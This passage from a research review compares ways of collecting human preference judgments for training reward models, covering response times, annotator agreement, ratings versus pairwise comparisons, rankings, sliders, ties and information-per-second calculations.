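Ordering the comparisons by response time did no better than ordering them randomly, and worse than not ordering them. The stated grades improved the score by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). The gain was small partly because annotators said "slight" more often than "clear", so a third of the comparisons had no partner with a different grade and provided no information about strength. People's reports of how strongly they prefer something are also noisy.

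Agreement was the only signal that clearly helped. Kaufmann and colleagues measured it by counting a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, with a minus sign for votes against the chosen reply, and averaging over the four people. Three clear votes for a reply and one slight vote against it give 0.625. Using the same numbers as soft labels in the Bradley-Terry loss gained only 0.5 points, which was not significant, so sorting the comparisons made better use of the votes than setting target probabilities.

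With annotator agreement as its measure of preference strength, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry using about 30% fewer pairs, but four people had judged each of those pairs. It therefore needed about 70 pairs, or 280 judgments, for every 100 judgments that Bradley-Terry used. Developers who already collect several votes per pair can use the method without collecting more. For developers who collect one vote per pair, the experiment doesn't show that three more votes on an old pair are better than one vote on each of three new pairs. The advantage over Bradley-Terry disappeared when the researchers shuffled half of the agreement values, so the signal has to be fairly clean.

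#### Slow answers and long texts

Annotators may answer slowly because the replies are long rather than because the choice is close. Kaufmann and colleagues tried to allow for this by sorting the MultiPref comparisons into eight groups by length and comparing each annotator's times only within a group. Changing the number of groups, or not grouping at all, made very little difference to the results.

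For a typical annotator, response time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only -0.08 with agreement, where a negative value means that faster answers went with stronger agreement. When Kaufmann and colleagues held length roughly constant, the correlation with agreement shrank to -0.05. Longer replies tended to produce slightly weaker agreement, so part of the weak link between response time and agreement was due to length. The objection is therefore largely right in this dataset, because grouping by length removes the false signal but leaves almost no information about preference strength.

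Response time also depends on things other than length. MultiPref's annotators had to grade their preference, judge each reply on several qualities and give reasons, and the recorded time covers all of this. Tired or careful people answer slowly regardless of the gap between the replies. Careless people answer quickly, so the method treats their choices as strong preferences. If an annotator quickly picks the more polished reply and misses a serious error in it, the method would infer a strong preference for the worse reply.

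Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response times could be more useful when people only have to click on the better reply. The tilted-bar experiment that Xing reanalysed had roughly that design, with nothing to read, but response times still carried very little information about the size of the gap.

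## Time, effort and consistency of people answering each kind of question

Response times may reveal little about the strength of a preference, but they do show what a question costs the person answering it. The broadest comparison on real people is *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, which its authors wrote in 2022 and released in October 2026. Its 360 online participants each used one of six interfaces to steer a program towards a result they liked. Half of them worked on summaries of news articles and half on the colours of photographs. The interfaces were:

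- one version at a time, rated on a slider
- two versions, with a choice between them or a tie
- several versions, each rated on its own slider
- several versions, ranked without ties
- several versions, ranked with ties allowed
- several versions, ranked with distances, where people dragged each version to a position on a scale from "terrible" to "excellent"

Every interface also had an "I don't know" option. After each round, an optimizer, a program that searches for the best settings, used the answers to choose new settings for the summarizer or the photo editor. Participants could stop once they were satisfied, up to a limit of 20 rounds.

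People who rated one version at a time needed more rounds than people who compared pairs. Lists took longer per round than pairs. For summaries, lists and pairs took about the same time per item (p = 0.697). For photographs, pairs were faster per item (p = 0.001), although the researchers conclude that lists took no extra time per item. They report test statistics instead of average times, but they paid £9 an hour, which came to between £3 and £9 depending on the typical time for each condition, so sessions lasted roughly 20 minutes to an hour.

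Choosing between two summaries took no longer than rating one (p = 0.168), probably in part because the optimizer put the best summary found so far into each new pair. After the first few rounds, people had only one new summary to read each time. A developer who shows annotators two new replies to every prompt probably won't get the same result.

Participants in the text task ticked "I don't know" about six times as often when the ranking allowed no ties as when it allowed them, so forcing people to order the versions didn't make them surer of the order. The optimizer discarded both ties and "I don't know" answers.

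The researchers recommend ranking with distances, mainly because it led to the highest utility. They measured utility by people's own ratings where available and by the optimizer's estimates otherwise. For photographs, ranking with distances beat all five other interfaces. For summaries, however, pairs led to higher utility (p < 0.001), and the two other rankings did about as well as ranking with distances. Estimated utility is also a weak basis for comparing interfaces, because the optimizer calculates it from each interface's answers alone, so the scales may not match.

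The interfaces hardly differed on an outside measure, which scored each summary by how many words it shared with one written by a person. Of 20 comparisons on such scores between ranking with distances and the other interfaces, only one had a p-value below 0.05, as many as chance alone would be expected to produce. The scores did not rise over the rounds either, although the summaries got shorter. The summarizer was a compressed version of BART, a language model from 2019, so it may not have produced many good summaries for participants to find. The rating interfaces also used a different optimizer from the others. Each optimizer beat random search on artificial problems, but some of the extra rounds that raters needed could still be due to this difference.

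### The same experts rating and comparing

Each participant in that study used only one interface, so differences between people could obscure differences between queries. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same people give both ratings and comparisons. They recruited 15 specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three kinds of painting. Each expert rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as brush technique and composition, then rested for two days before comparing 612 pairs of those paintings on the same qualities, with ties allowed.

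The experts' ratings were miscalibrated, even though each expert studied reference paintings for every point on the scale before starting and could look at them again at any time. Individual experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at the extremes, 1 or 5, ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this variation may be because the three groups judged different paintings.

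Experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's answers into a ranking and correlated it with the ranking from all five experts in the group. The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. They also used each expert's ratings to work out which painting the expert favoured in each of the 612 pairs. All five experts agreed on 29% of pairs based on their ratings, and on 42% when they compared the paintings directly.

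In the pairwise comparisons, some experts never called a tie, while others called one in up to 26% of pairs. Experts who called more ties tended to agree less with the group. One expert chose the first painting 53% of the time and another chose it 70% of the time. If the program assigned positions at random, the second expert had a strong habit of favouring one side.

Rating a painting on all five qualities typically took 12 to 46 seconds, depending on the expert. A comparison took 21 to 28 seconds. But there were far more pairs than paintings, so the 15 experts spent about 7 hours rating and 108 hours comparing.

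Zhao and colleagues conclude that comparisons extract more reliable information from each annotator. The rankings from one expert's comparisons had an average correlation of 0.86 with the full group's, against 0.79 for one expert's ratings. But each expert spent over 7 hours comparing and only about 28 minutes rating. Three experts' ratings together reached 0.91 in about an hour and a half of total work, so at the same hourly rate they would cost less than one expert's comparisons.

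This calculation is rough, because the researchers checked ratings against the group's ratings and comparisons against the group's comparisons. Fewer comparisons might also have been enough. When the researchers tested subsets of pairs, using an AI model's judgments in place of the experts', the ranking barely changed after well under 612 pairs. However, the experts always rated the paintings before comparing them, and this familiarity may have made the comparisons faster and more consistent.

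### Reading time and deciding time

Looking at the items takes up much of the time people need to answer a question. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (Hui and Berberich, 2017) measured this time separately from the time spent choosing an answer. Online workers judged how well web pages matched search queries, and had to click a button after reading before they could see the possible answers. For each of 12 queries, workers either graded 12 pages as non-relevant, relevant or highly relevant, or compared all 66 pairs of those pages, with or without the option of a tie.

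The table shows average times and two measures of agreement. Both measures are versions of kappa, where 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The last column compares the workers' combined answers with those of trained judges from TREC, a long-running series of search engine evaluations.

| Question | Seconds to decide | Seconds in total | Agreement among workers | Agreement with trained judges |
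|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade one page | 2.6 | 24.2 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Compare two pages, no ties | 1.8 | 34.2 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Compare two pages, ties allowed | 2.1 | 32.4 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The 0.53 figure is based on the assumption that workers who could not call a tie would match the trained judges half the time on pairs of pages the judges had graded the same.

In Hui and Berberich's study, online workers took about two seconds to decide, whatever the question, but a comparison took 41% longer in total than a grade because it meant reading two pages. In an earlier study they cite, trained judges took 40% less time to compare two documents than to grade one. Hui and Berberich suggest that the results may differ because online workers are less skilled at reading and judging.

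At these speeds, one worker could grade all 12 pages for a query in about 5 minutes, while comparing all 66 pairs would take about 38. A sorting program that skips pairs whose order follows from earlier answers would reduce this to about 30 comparisons, or 17 minutes. That is still more than three times as long as grading, but three grades can't put 12 pages in a complete order.

### Ties and circular answers

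Sorting works only if answers are transitive, meaning that when A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Hui and Berberich checked this for every set of three pages, after combining at least three workers' votes on each pair. They found that 96% of the sets were transitive without ties, but only 75% with ties.

About four-fifths of the transitivity failures involved more than one tie. Sets were transitive 98% of the time with no ties, 90% with one tie, and 32% with two or three. People often judged A equal to B and B equal to C, but preferred A to C.

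People's ties can look inconsistent even when they answer accurately. Suppose three pages have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and people notice a difference only when the gap is at least 1.5. They will call the first two pages tied and the last two tied, but prefer the third page to the first. A program that treats ties as exact equality would wrongly infer from the two ties that the first and third pages are equally good.

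Hui and Berberich also found that workers disagreed most about whether a difference was big enough to count, with some choosing a tie where others chose a slight preference. This is miscalibration again, since each worker has to decide how small a gap to ignore. Hui and Berberich conclude that developers should use ties with caution, especially if they plan to infer some answers from others.

Without a tie option, people can't report that two items are equally good, and *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces* suggests that many will choose "I don't know" instead if they can. A forced choice suits a program that sorts items, but a tie button is more useful for finding out which differences people can't see, as long as the program doesn't infer further ties from the ones it collects.

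Each painting expert's answers were intransitive for only 0.1% to 4.5% of the sets of three paintings, even though the experts could call ties. Hui and Berberich's test was harder in one way, because different workers usually judged the three pairs in a set, so their answers could conflict even if each worker was consistent.

### Faster work can be harder

Time is easy to record, but it doesn't measure how hard people have to concentrate or how tired they become. To measure these, psychologists often use NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which people score a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers who collect preferences often ask only one or two questions of their own instead.

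A third measure is consistency, the share of repeated questions that a person answers the same way. It is lower than the share of good answers. Someone who picks the better of two items 90% of the time will give the same answer twice only 82% of the time, because they must be right both times or wrong both times. A person can also be consistent without answering well, for example by always clicking on the left item when the items keep their positions.

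Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a tool that was faster but more demanding. It shows a chart of many clips of a simulated robot, sorted by similarity. The annotator selects two groups of clips and says which is closer to the desired behaviour. The program turns that one answer into as many pairwise preferences as there are clips in the larger group.

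Ten people who use reinforcement learning in their daily work spent 21 minutes with this group tool and 21 minutes comparing single pairs. The researchers varied which came first, so practice should not have favoured either method. All participants had the same goal, a one-legged robot that moves to the right, so the researchers could check each preference against the true reward. Participants gave 87% more preferences with the group tool, with an error rate of 10.8%, compared with 12.8% for single pairs.

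The 87% overstates the gain because the extra preferences, like the pairs taken from a ranking, are not independent answers. The robots trained on group comparisons earned a higher average reward (1,043 against 648), but with ten participants the difference was not statistically significant.

Nine of the ten experts felt they had more control with the group tool. Participants rated it more efficient and more useful, but found single pairs easier to use. The participant whose robot performed best said that choosing between two clips was "less cognitively demanding". The session was too short to show whether the extra effort would tire people over a full day of annotation.

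In *FARPLS* (Lyu, Bai and colleagues, 2024), 42 people compared videos of a robot arm moving a can. Half used an ordinary interface with two videos side by side. The other half used one that also marked key moments, such as collisions, and showed where a movement was unusual. Each person compared 105 different pairs, plus 10 repeats to check consistency.

People with the extra information took 39% longer on average (1,877 seconds against 1,350), but they gave the same answer to 89% of the repeated questions, against 79% for the other group. They also found the work less boring, with an average rating of 4.2 against 5.0 on a seven-point scale, and did not find it significantly more mentally challenging (p = 0.44).

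Lyu and colleagues can't tell which part of the interface improved consistency. It also chose the order of the pairs, starting with movements that differed clearly, and after each repeated question it either praised people for being careful or suggested a break. These messages alone may have made people more careful. People's confidence was a poor guide to their consistency, since the two groups were about equally confident (p = 0.20).

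Speed can't be used to detect fatigue. Both groups in this study became faster as they went on, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to growing familiarity with the task, but tired or bored people can also speed up by looking less carefully. To tell practice from fatigue, a researcher would have to check whether consistency falls as the answers get faster. In a preliminary study, 12 people took about 15 minutes on average to compare 36 pairs, and several said they were already bored and mentally exhausted.

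### Sliders against repeated choices

Sliders appear to take little effort when people use them to find the best version of something. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Three-Alternative Forced Choice Method*, Cherepkova, Amirshahi and Pedersen (2024) asked people to choose the contrast they preferred for 499 photographs of mountains. People first picked the best of three versions repeatedly while a program narrowed the range, which took 10 to 30 choices per photograph. Later, the same people set the contrast of each photograph with a slider. The researchers repeated 100 photographs in each method and analysed the answers of 15 people, after excluding four whose answers were unreliable.

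The 120 photographs took about 8 minutes with the slider (4 seconds each) and about an hour and a half with repeated choices (45 seconds each). A single three-way choice therefore took between 1.5 and 4.5 seconds, about as long as setting the slider once.

People were also more consistent with the slider on repeated photographs, but the design makes this hard to interpret. The slider stayed where the person had left it for the previous photograph, so someone who barely moved it would give similar answers to every photograph, including the repeats. But each choice started from a random contrast. Everyone also used the slider last, after making thousands of choices about the same photographs.

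The two methods often gave different answers. Across the photographs, the correlation between a person's slider settings and the contrast they reached by choosing ranged from 0.01 to 0.46. Part of the difference was noise, because averaging more answers reduced it. On a scale from -1 to 1, the average gap between the methods was 0.27 for photographs people judged once with each method, and 0.20 when the researchers averaged five answers per photograph. Cherepkova and colleagues conclude that neither method can replace the other. They suggest using the slider when there are many images and little time, and showing each image at least twice.

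Earlier studies of sliders, which Cherepkova and colleagues review, also disagree. Jin and Keelan (2010) found that a slider halved the time per judgment of image quality and matched objective measures of quality better than ratings or pairwise comparisons did. Wier, Jesteadt and Green (1976) measured the smallest difference in pitch people can hear, and found that choosing between sounds gave more reliable results than adjusting one sound to match another. The adjustment task is closer to a perceptual adjustment query, because it has a fixed reference.

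### What nobody has timed

None of these studies measured how much time and effort a perceptual adjustment query (PAQ) takes. In Cherepkova and colleagues' study, people only had to find the contrast they liked best and had no reference image to compare it with. Xu and colleagues tested the PAQ only in simulation. Chen and colleagues reported no answer times for their colour study, and no repeated questions in either that study or their later study of faces.

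The available figures suggest that collecting PAQs takes about as much total time as collecting triplets. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, PAQs save time only if each one takes less than about 1.7 times as long as a triplet. Workers in Tamuz and colleagues' study took 2.4 seconds per triplet, which puts the limit at about 4 seconds. People took about that long to set the contrast slider when they had no reference to check. But these times come from different tasks and different people, and the simulated annotators made no mistakes, so in practice PAQs could take more or less time than triplets.

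Researchers have timed people's answers to similarity triplets and done some checks of consistency, but answer times don't measure how tiring the questions are. For edits, Gao et al. and Misra et al. measured effort by the number of tokens changed, which leaves out the time people spend reading and checking the draft.

It would not be difficult to test the PAQ directly by having the same people answer PAQs, triplets and pairwise comparisons about the same items, in blocks whose order varies from person to person. The researchers would time each answer, repeat some questions in every block, and ask about mental demand after each block. The slider would have to start at a random position, so that people who left it alone would not appear consistent. Ten repeated questions per person, as in Lyu and colleagues' study, would be enough to compare groups but too few to judge one person, because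 each answer shifts that person's score by 10 percentage points.

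## Choosing questions by information per second

Answer times help in choosing a query only when set against what the answers tell the learner. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues combine the two in the information rate:

R = (expected information from one answer) / (expected cost of one answer)

If information is measured in bits and the annotator's time in seconds, R is in bits per second. When two outputs differ in utility by 4 and the learner doesn't know which is better, a comparison provides 0.87 bits. If the annotator answers in 5 seconds, the rate is 0.17 bits per second. A query that provides 1.2 bits but takes 10 seconds has a rate of 0.12 bits per second. To gather the same information, it needs fewer answers than the comparison but more of the annotator's time.

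### Teaching a program which words are positive

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues applied the idea to the word-sorting task whose timings appeared near the start. Their program describes each word by 301 numbers, mostly taken from an existing embedding, and looks for 301 weights that give positive words a positive score and negative words a negative one. The response model uses a logistic curve, like Bradley-Terry's, to turn a word's score into the chance that an annotator labels it "positive". Picks and rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, with utility replaced by the word's score multiplied by a number k, which is larger for more consistent annotators. Annotators who rank also mark where the positive words end. The model assumes that how positive a word seems to people rises linearly with its score. In the word data, this linear relationship explained only 41% of the variation in human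 ratings, and the model treats the rest as noise.

The program chooses its questions by mutual information. It draws many sets of weights that fit the answers so far and looks for words on which these sets give confident but conflicting predictions. There are about 26 trillion ways to choose four words from 5,000, so it adds one word at a time.

After each answer, the program applies Bayes' rule, raising the probability of the weights that made the answer likely and lowering the probability of the rest. The exact result has no simple formula, so the program approximates it with the closest normal distribution. It treats a ranking as a series of picks, starting from the top.

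The table repeats the times and numbers of answers given earlier for 75% accuracy and adds two columns of bits. The bits are upper limits, calculated from the number of possible answers.

| Query | Most bits | Seconds per answer | Most bits per second | Answers needed | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1.0 | 4.4 | 0.23 | 1,310 | 95 |
| Pick one of four and label it | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.46 | 468 | 51 |
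| Rank four and mark where the positive words end | 6.9 | 17.3 | 0.40 | 191 | 55 |

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues give the ranking a maximum of about 4.3 bits, which is too low. Four words can be ordered in 24 ways and the mark can go in five places, so there are 120 possible answers, and log2(120) is 6.9. The correction matters because 4.3 bits in 17.3 seconds would be hardly better than labelling. The corrected limits match the simulation well. Labels took 2.8 times as many answers as picks, and the limit for a pick is 3.0 times the limit for a label. For rankings, both ratios are 6.9.

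Picking beats ranking by only four minutes, and that margin comes from ten simulated runs. The researchers simulated each annotator by drawing a score for each word from a distribution with the mean and spread of real people's ratings, then answering according to those scores. These simulated annotators disagree with each other as people do, but they never tire or misread the screen. People may make more mistakes when ranking. Of the 101 online workers the researchers timed, 83 passed easy checks when picking and 63 when ranking, although each check contained only two words, such as "happy" and "sad".

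The labelling time of 4.37 seconds is the least reliable number in the table, because nobody timed plain labelling. It is the average of the predictions from the fitted lines for picking and ranking at a list length of one word. If a practised worker can label a word in less than 2.3 seconds, labelling takes less total time than picking, and the order of the three queries changes.

By the researchers' estimates, ranking yields more information per second than picking at every list length, and ranking ten words yields the most. They report that choosing queries by information rate cut learning time by more than 57% compared with labels. But they timed only lists of two to eight words, and the choice of ten assumes that ranking time grows linearly with length. A curve that grows with the square of the length fits the times almost as well, explaining 36% of their variation against 37% for the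 straight line. If each ranking gives its maximum number of bits, the information rate keeps rising with list length under the linear fit but peaks at seven or eight words under the squared one.

### When a richer question pays

Suppose one query needs n₁ answers of t₁ seconds each, and a richer one needs only n₂ answers but takes t₂ seconds. The richer query saves time if n₂t₂ < n₁t₁, which is the same as

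t₂/t₁ < n₁/n₂

A richer query saves time only if it cuts the number of answers needed by a larger factor than it lengthens each answer. Ranking four words cuts the number of answers by a factor of 2.45 compared with picking one of four, but each answer takes 2.65 times as long, so ranking is slightly slower overall.

The percentage by which each answer can take longer, without increasing total time, is larger than the percentage of answers saved. The slider needed 40% fewer answers in simulation, so each answer could take up to 67% longer. If real annotators' errors raised the number of slider answers from 600 to 800, each could take only 25% longer.

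Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also simulated judgments of whether landscape photographs are beautiful. Ranking four photographs at a time reached 63% accuracy with 84% fewer answers than labelling them one at a time, so ranking saves time if each ranking takes less than 6.25 times as long as a label. Nobody timed people on this task, but looking at four photographs should take only about four times as long as looking at one, which leaves some time to put them in order.

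Both the rate and the rule can mislead if the bits are irrelevant to the decision. In a search for the best few of many items, knowing the average quality of the whole set can't change the choice. Ratings reveal that average and comparisons don't, so a program that counts every bit equally will ask for too many ratings. Goldberger and Rudi (2026) report in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* that they made this mistake at first.

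### Long answers change the order

The time for one query is roughly the number of new items times the reading time per item, plus the time to decide. A word takes a moment to read, while a 250-word reply from an AI system takes about a minute, after which the annotator decides in a few seconds.

The next table shows how much difference this makes. It uses **invented times** of 2 seconds to decide between two items, 4 to pick the best of four and 20 to put four in order. The second column repeats, from the earlier Plackett-Luce calculation, the number of separate comparisons each query is equivalent to.

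| Query | Worth in comparisons | Worth per minute, items read in 1 second | Worth per minute, items read in 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two | 1.0 | 15.0 | 0.49 |
| Pick the best of four | 1.5 | 11.3 | 0.37 |
| Rank four | 3.8 | 9.5 | 0.88 |

Comparing gives the most information per second when items are short, and ranking gives the least. When items are long, ranking is best by a wide margin, because a full ranking gets more information out of the time already spent reading. On these numbers, ranking overtakes comparing once an item takes more than about 3.4 seconds to read. Picking the best of four does badly with long items because the annotator reads four replies but doesn't rank the three that weren't picked.

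This advantage depends on how well annotators remember the replies. If they have to read each of the four replies twice to rank them, the ranking takes 500 seconds and yields the equivalent of 0.46 comparisons per minute, slightly less than ordinary comparisons do. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a later paper by Shah's group, says that choices become noisier as people see more items at once, and cites advice to show no more than seven. It also proves that asking people to pick the best of more items improves accuracy only by a constant factor. For a fixed number of options, the total squared error for d items and n answers shrinks as d²/n, as it does for pairs.

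Developers can also reduce reading by carrying one reply over into the next question, so that the annotator reads only one new reply each time. With the invented times, a comparison then takes 62 seconds instead of 122. Whether this helps depends on which reply they carry over. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* gives a formula for answers that report the size of the gap between two replies, plus noise, and I used it to make rough estimates for 100 replies. If annotators compare every reply with the same fixed reference, the learner needs about twice as many answers as it would with comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, which cancels the time saved on reading. If they compare each reply only with the next one in a chain, the learner needs about 34 times as many answers, because errors add up along the 99 links between the first and last replies.

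### When a score beats a comparison

A rating takes less time to read than a comparison because it involves only one item, but the time saved may not make up for its noise. Shah and colleagues compared their error rates experimentally. When people estimated the distances between pairs of cities, their estimates put two distances in the wrong order 46% of the time, while direct comparisons were wrong 17% of the time. For the ages of people in photographs, the gap was much smaller, 17% for estimates and 13% for direct comparisons.

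Shah and colleagues report the time for a whole task, but calculating an information rate requires the time per answer. The comparing group saw the questions in pairs, which suggests that it gave half as many answers. If so, comparing was much faster per answer than estimating in some tasks and no faster in others. Comparing city distances would have taken 10.5 seconds, compared with 19 for estimating one, while comparing two circles would have taken about 8 seconds, compared with about 7 for estimating one circle's area.

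The bounds that Shah and colleagues prove are too loose to settle how much noise a comparison can have before ratings do better. A standard large-sample calculation gives a usable rule for items of similar quality. With n answers spread evenly over d items, the average squared error per item is about

- ratings: dσr²/n
- comparisons: 0.79·dσc²/n

where σr and σc are the standard deviations of the noise in one rating and in one comparison. For the same number of answers, comparisons win if σc is less than 1.13 times σr. If people compared two items by silently scoring both and subtracting, the noise of the two scores would combine and σc would be 1.41 times σr. Ratings would then win, and a learner would need 57% more comparisons than ratings for the same accuracy. Comparisons can win only because, as Shah and colleagues found, people judge a pair more accurately than that.

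If a comparison takes as long as c ratings, the limit falls to 1.13/√c, which is 0.80 for c = 2, 0.65 for c = 3 and 0.40 for c = 8. The rule overvalues comparisons when items differ widely, because the answers become predictable. It also overvalues ratings when annotators use the scale differently, because it treats each rating as the true utility plus random noise.

### Mixing ratings and comparisons

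Two simulation studies from 2026 suggest that mixing ratings and comparisons can work better than using either alone. Fageot and colleagues put the two on one scale by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose utility the learner also has to estimate. A thumbs-up means the rated item beat the imaginary one.

The large gain from splitting the budget between ratings and comparisons required several conditions at once. In the simulation, the accuracy measure favoured the best items, a few items had extreme utilities, and the program used the ratings to pick promising items, then mostly compared those with each other. In a simpler test without these conditions, where each rating used as much of the budget as each comparison, ratings, comparisons and a mixture did almost equally well.

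These conditions explain why each type of query fails alone. Ratings saturate. An item whose utility is 10 above the imaginary item's gets a thumbs-up 99.995% of the time, so ratings can barely distinguish it from an item 50 above. Comparisons can separate the two, but if the program picks pairs at random from 100 items, only about one question in 500 compares two of the top five. The learner that used only comparisons in this experiment had no ratings to guide its choice of pairs, so part of the gain comes from choosing pairs well, which a program could also do using earlier comparisons.

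The best result also used a large budget of 100,000 units for 100 items, where one unit covers one rating. Split evenly between ratings and comparisons, that would cover 500 ratings of each item and 6,250 comparisons in total. A developer with a few answers per item can't expect the same gain.

Goldberger and Rudi studied much smaller budgets, four units per item, for choosing the best few of 10 to 160 items. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating used one unit, and a comparison used two or three. They assumed that a rating is correct 75% of the time and that a comparison of two random items is correct 85% of the time.

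The program estimates each item's utility and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. It sets a cutoff so that, on average, the desired number of items lie above it. For each item currently in the chosen group, it calculates how far the item is expected to fall below the cutoff, counting cases above the cutoff as zero. For each item outside the group, it calculates how far the item is expected to rise above the cutoff, counting cases below it as zero. It then asks the question that most reduces the sum of these amounts per unit of cost, so its information rate counts only uncertainty that affects the choice.

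A simpler program would ask whichever question most improves the choice immediately. Goldberger and Rudi found that this program can get stuck. When no single answer would change which items it picks, it gives every question a value of zero, even if the choice is far from certain. Goldberger and Rudi therefore use this program only near the end of the budget, when there are no later questions to prepare for.

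In Goldberger and Rudi's simulations, the program mostly asked for ratings in the first half of the budget and gradually moved to comparisons of items near the cutoff. They measured loss as the difference in utility between the true best items and the items selected. Ratings alone lost 1.3 to 15.9 times as much as the program's mixture. Comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture when a comparison cost two units. When the cost rose to three, the loss grew by 57% to 167% for comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% for the mixture. A fixed rule that spent the first half of the budget on ratings and the second half on comparisons was often nearly as good, though the adaptive program beat it in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29%.

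The value of mixing therefore depends on how much longer a comparison takes than a rating, and these studies assumed that ratio. Measured ratios have been lower. Hui and Berberich's workers took 1.4 times as long to compare two web pages as to grade one. Reading alone can't push the ratio above two, because a comparison has only two items to read. For the ratio to reach three or eight, deciding between two items must be much harder than scoring one, as it might be for two expert explanations that are both good. If the ratio is two or less, and Goldberger and Rudi's other assumptions hold, a developer choosing the best few items gains little by adding ratings.

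### Costs that nobody measured

Some researchers measure the effort a query takes by counting its steps instead of timing it. Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, built a tool for decisions with competing goals, such as planning radiotherapy that gives a tumour a high dose and the bladder a low one. The user moves a slider to set a target or a strict limit for one of the goals. To compare this with other queries, the researchers counted a pairwise comparison as one "interaction unit", a slider adjustment as two and a ranking of k options as k.

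The units are reasonable guesses, but the result depends on them. Ten units of effort cover ten comparisons or five adjustments. If an adjustment really takes as much effort as four comparisons, the same effort covers only two adjustments.

The researchers later timed 21 online workers who chose magazine covers. On average, a comparison took 2.8 seconds, an adjustment 9.7, a full ranking 11.5 and a ranking of only the top three options 16.7. An adjustment therefore took as long as about 3.5 comparisons instead of two. Nobody had predicted by counting steps that the top-three ranking would take longer than the full one. The researchers suggest people spent the extra time deciding which options to rank.

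They then repeated two of their simulations with costs of three units for an adjustment, four for a full ranking and five for a partial one. Each method's score was the best utility it found, as a share of the best possible. For an engineering design problem, comparisons now tied with the basic version of the slider tool at 0.97, and a version that also suggested options the user might have missed reached 0.99. For radiotherapy planning, the slider tool kept a clear lead, 0.97 against 0.77. The corrected units still measure only time, and workers rated the mental effort of the slider tool at 3.75 out of 5, against 2.75 for comparisons.

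Chen, Truong and colleagues also compared the slider tool with pairwise comparisons under a time limit. An expert had 30 minutes with each to find radiotherapy plans for three past patients. On a scale where the plan that doctors had approved scores 1, the slider tool averaged 1.11 and pairwise comparisons 0.80. One expert and three cases are little evidence, and practice may have helped whichever method came later. The slider also let the expert enter dose limits that clinicians already know, whereas an annotator choosing between two chatbot replies has no such numbers to enter. But a fixed time limit accounts for all the time spent reading, deciding and operating the interface, so nobody has to estimate how long an answer takes.
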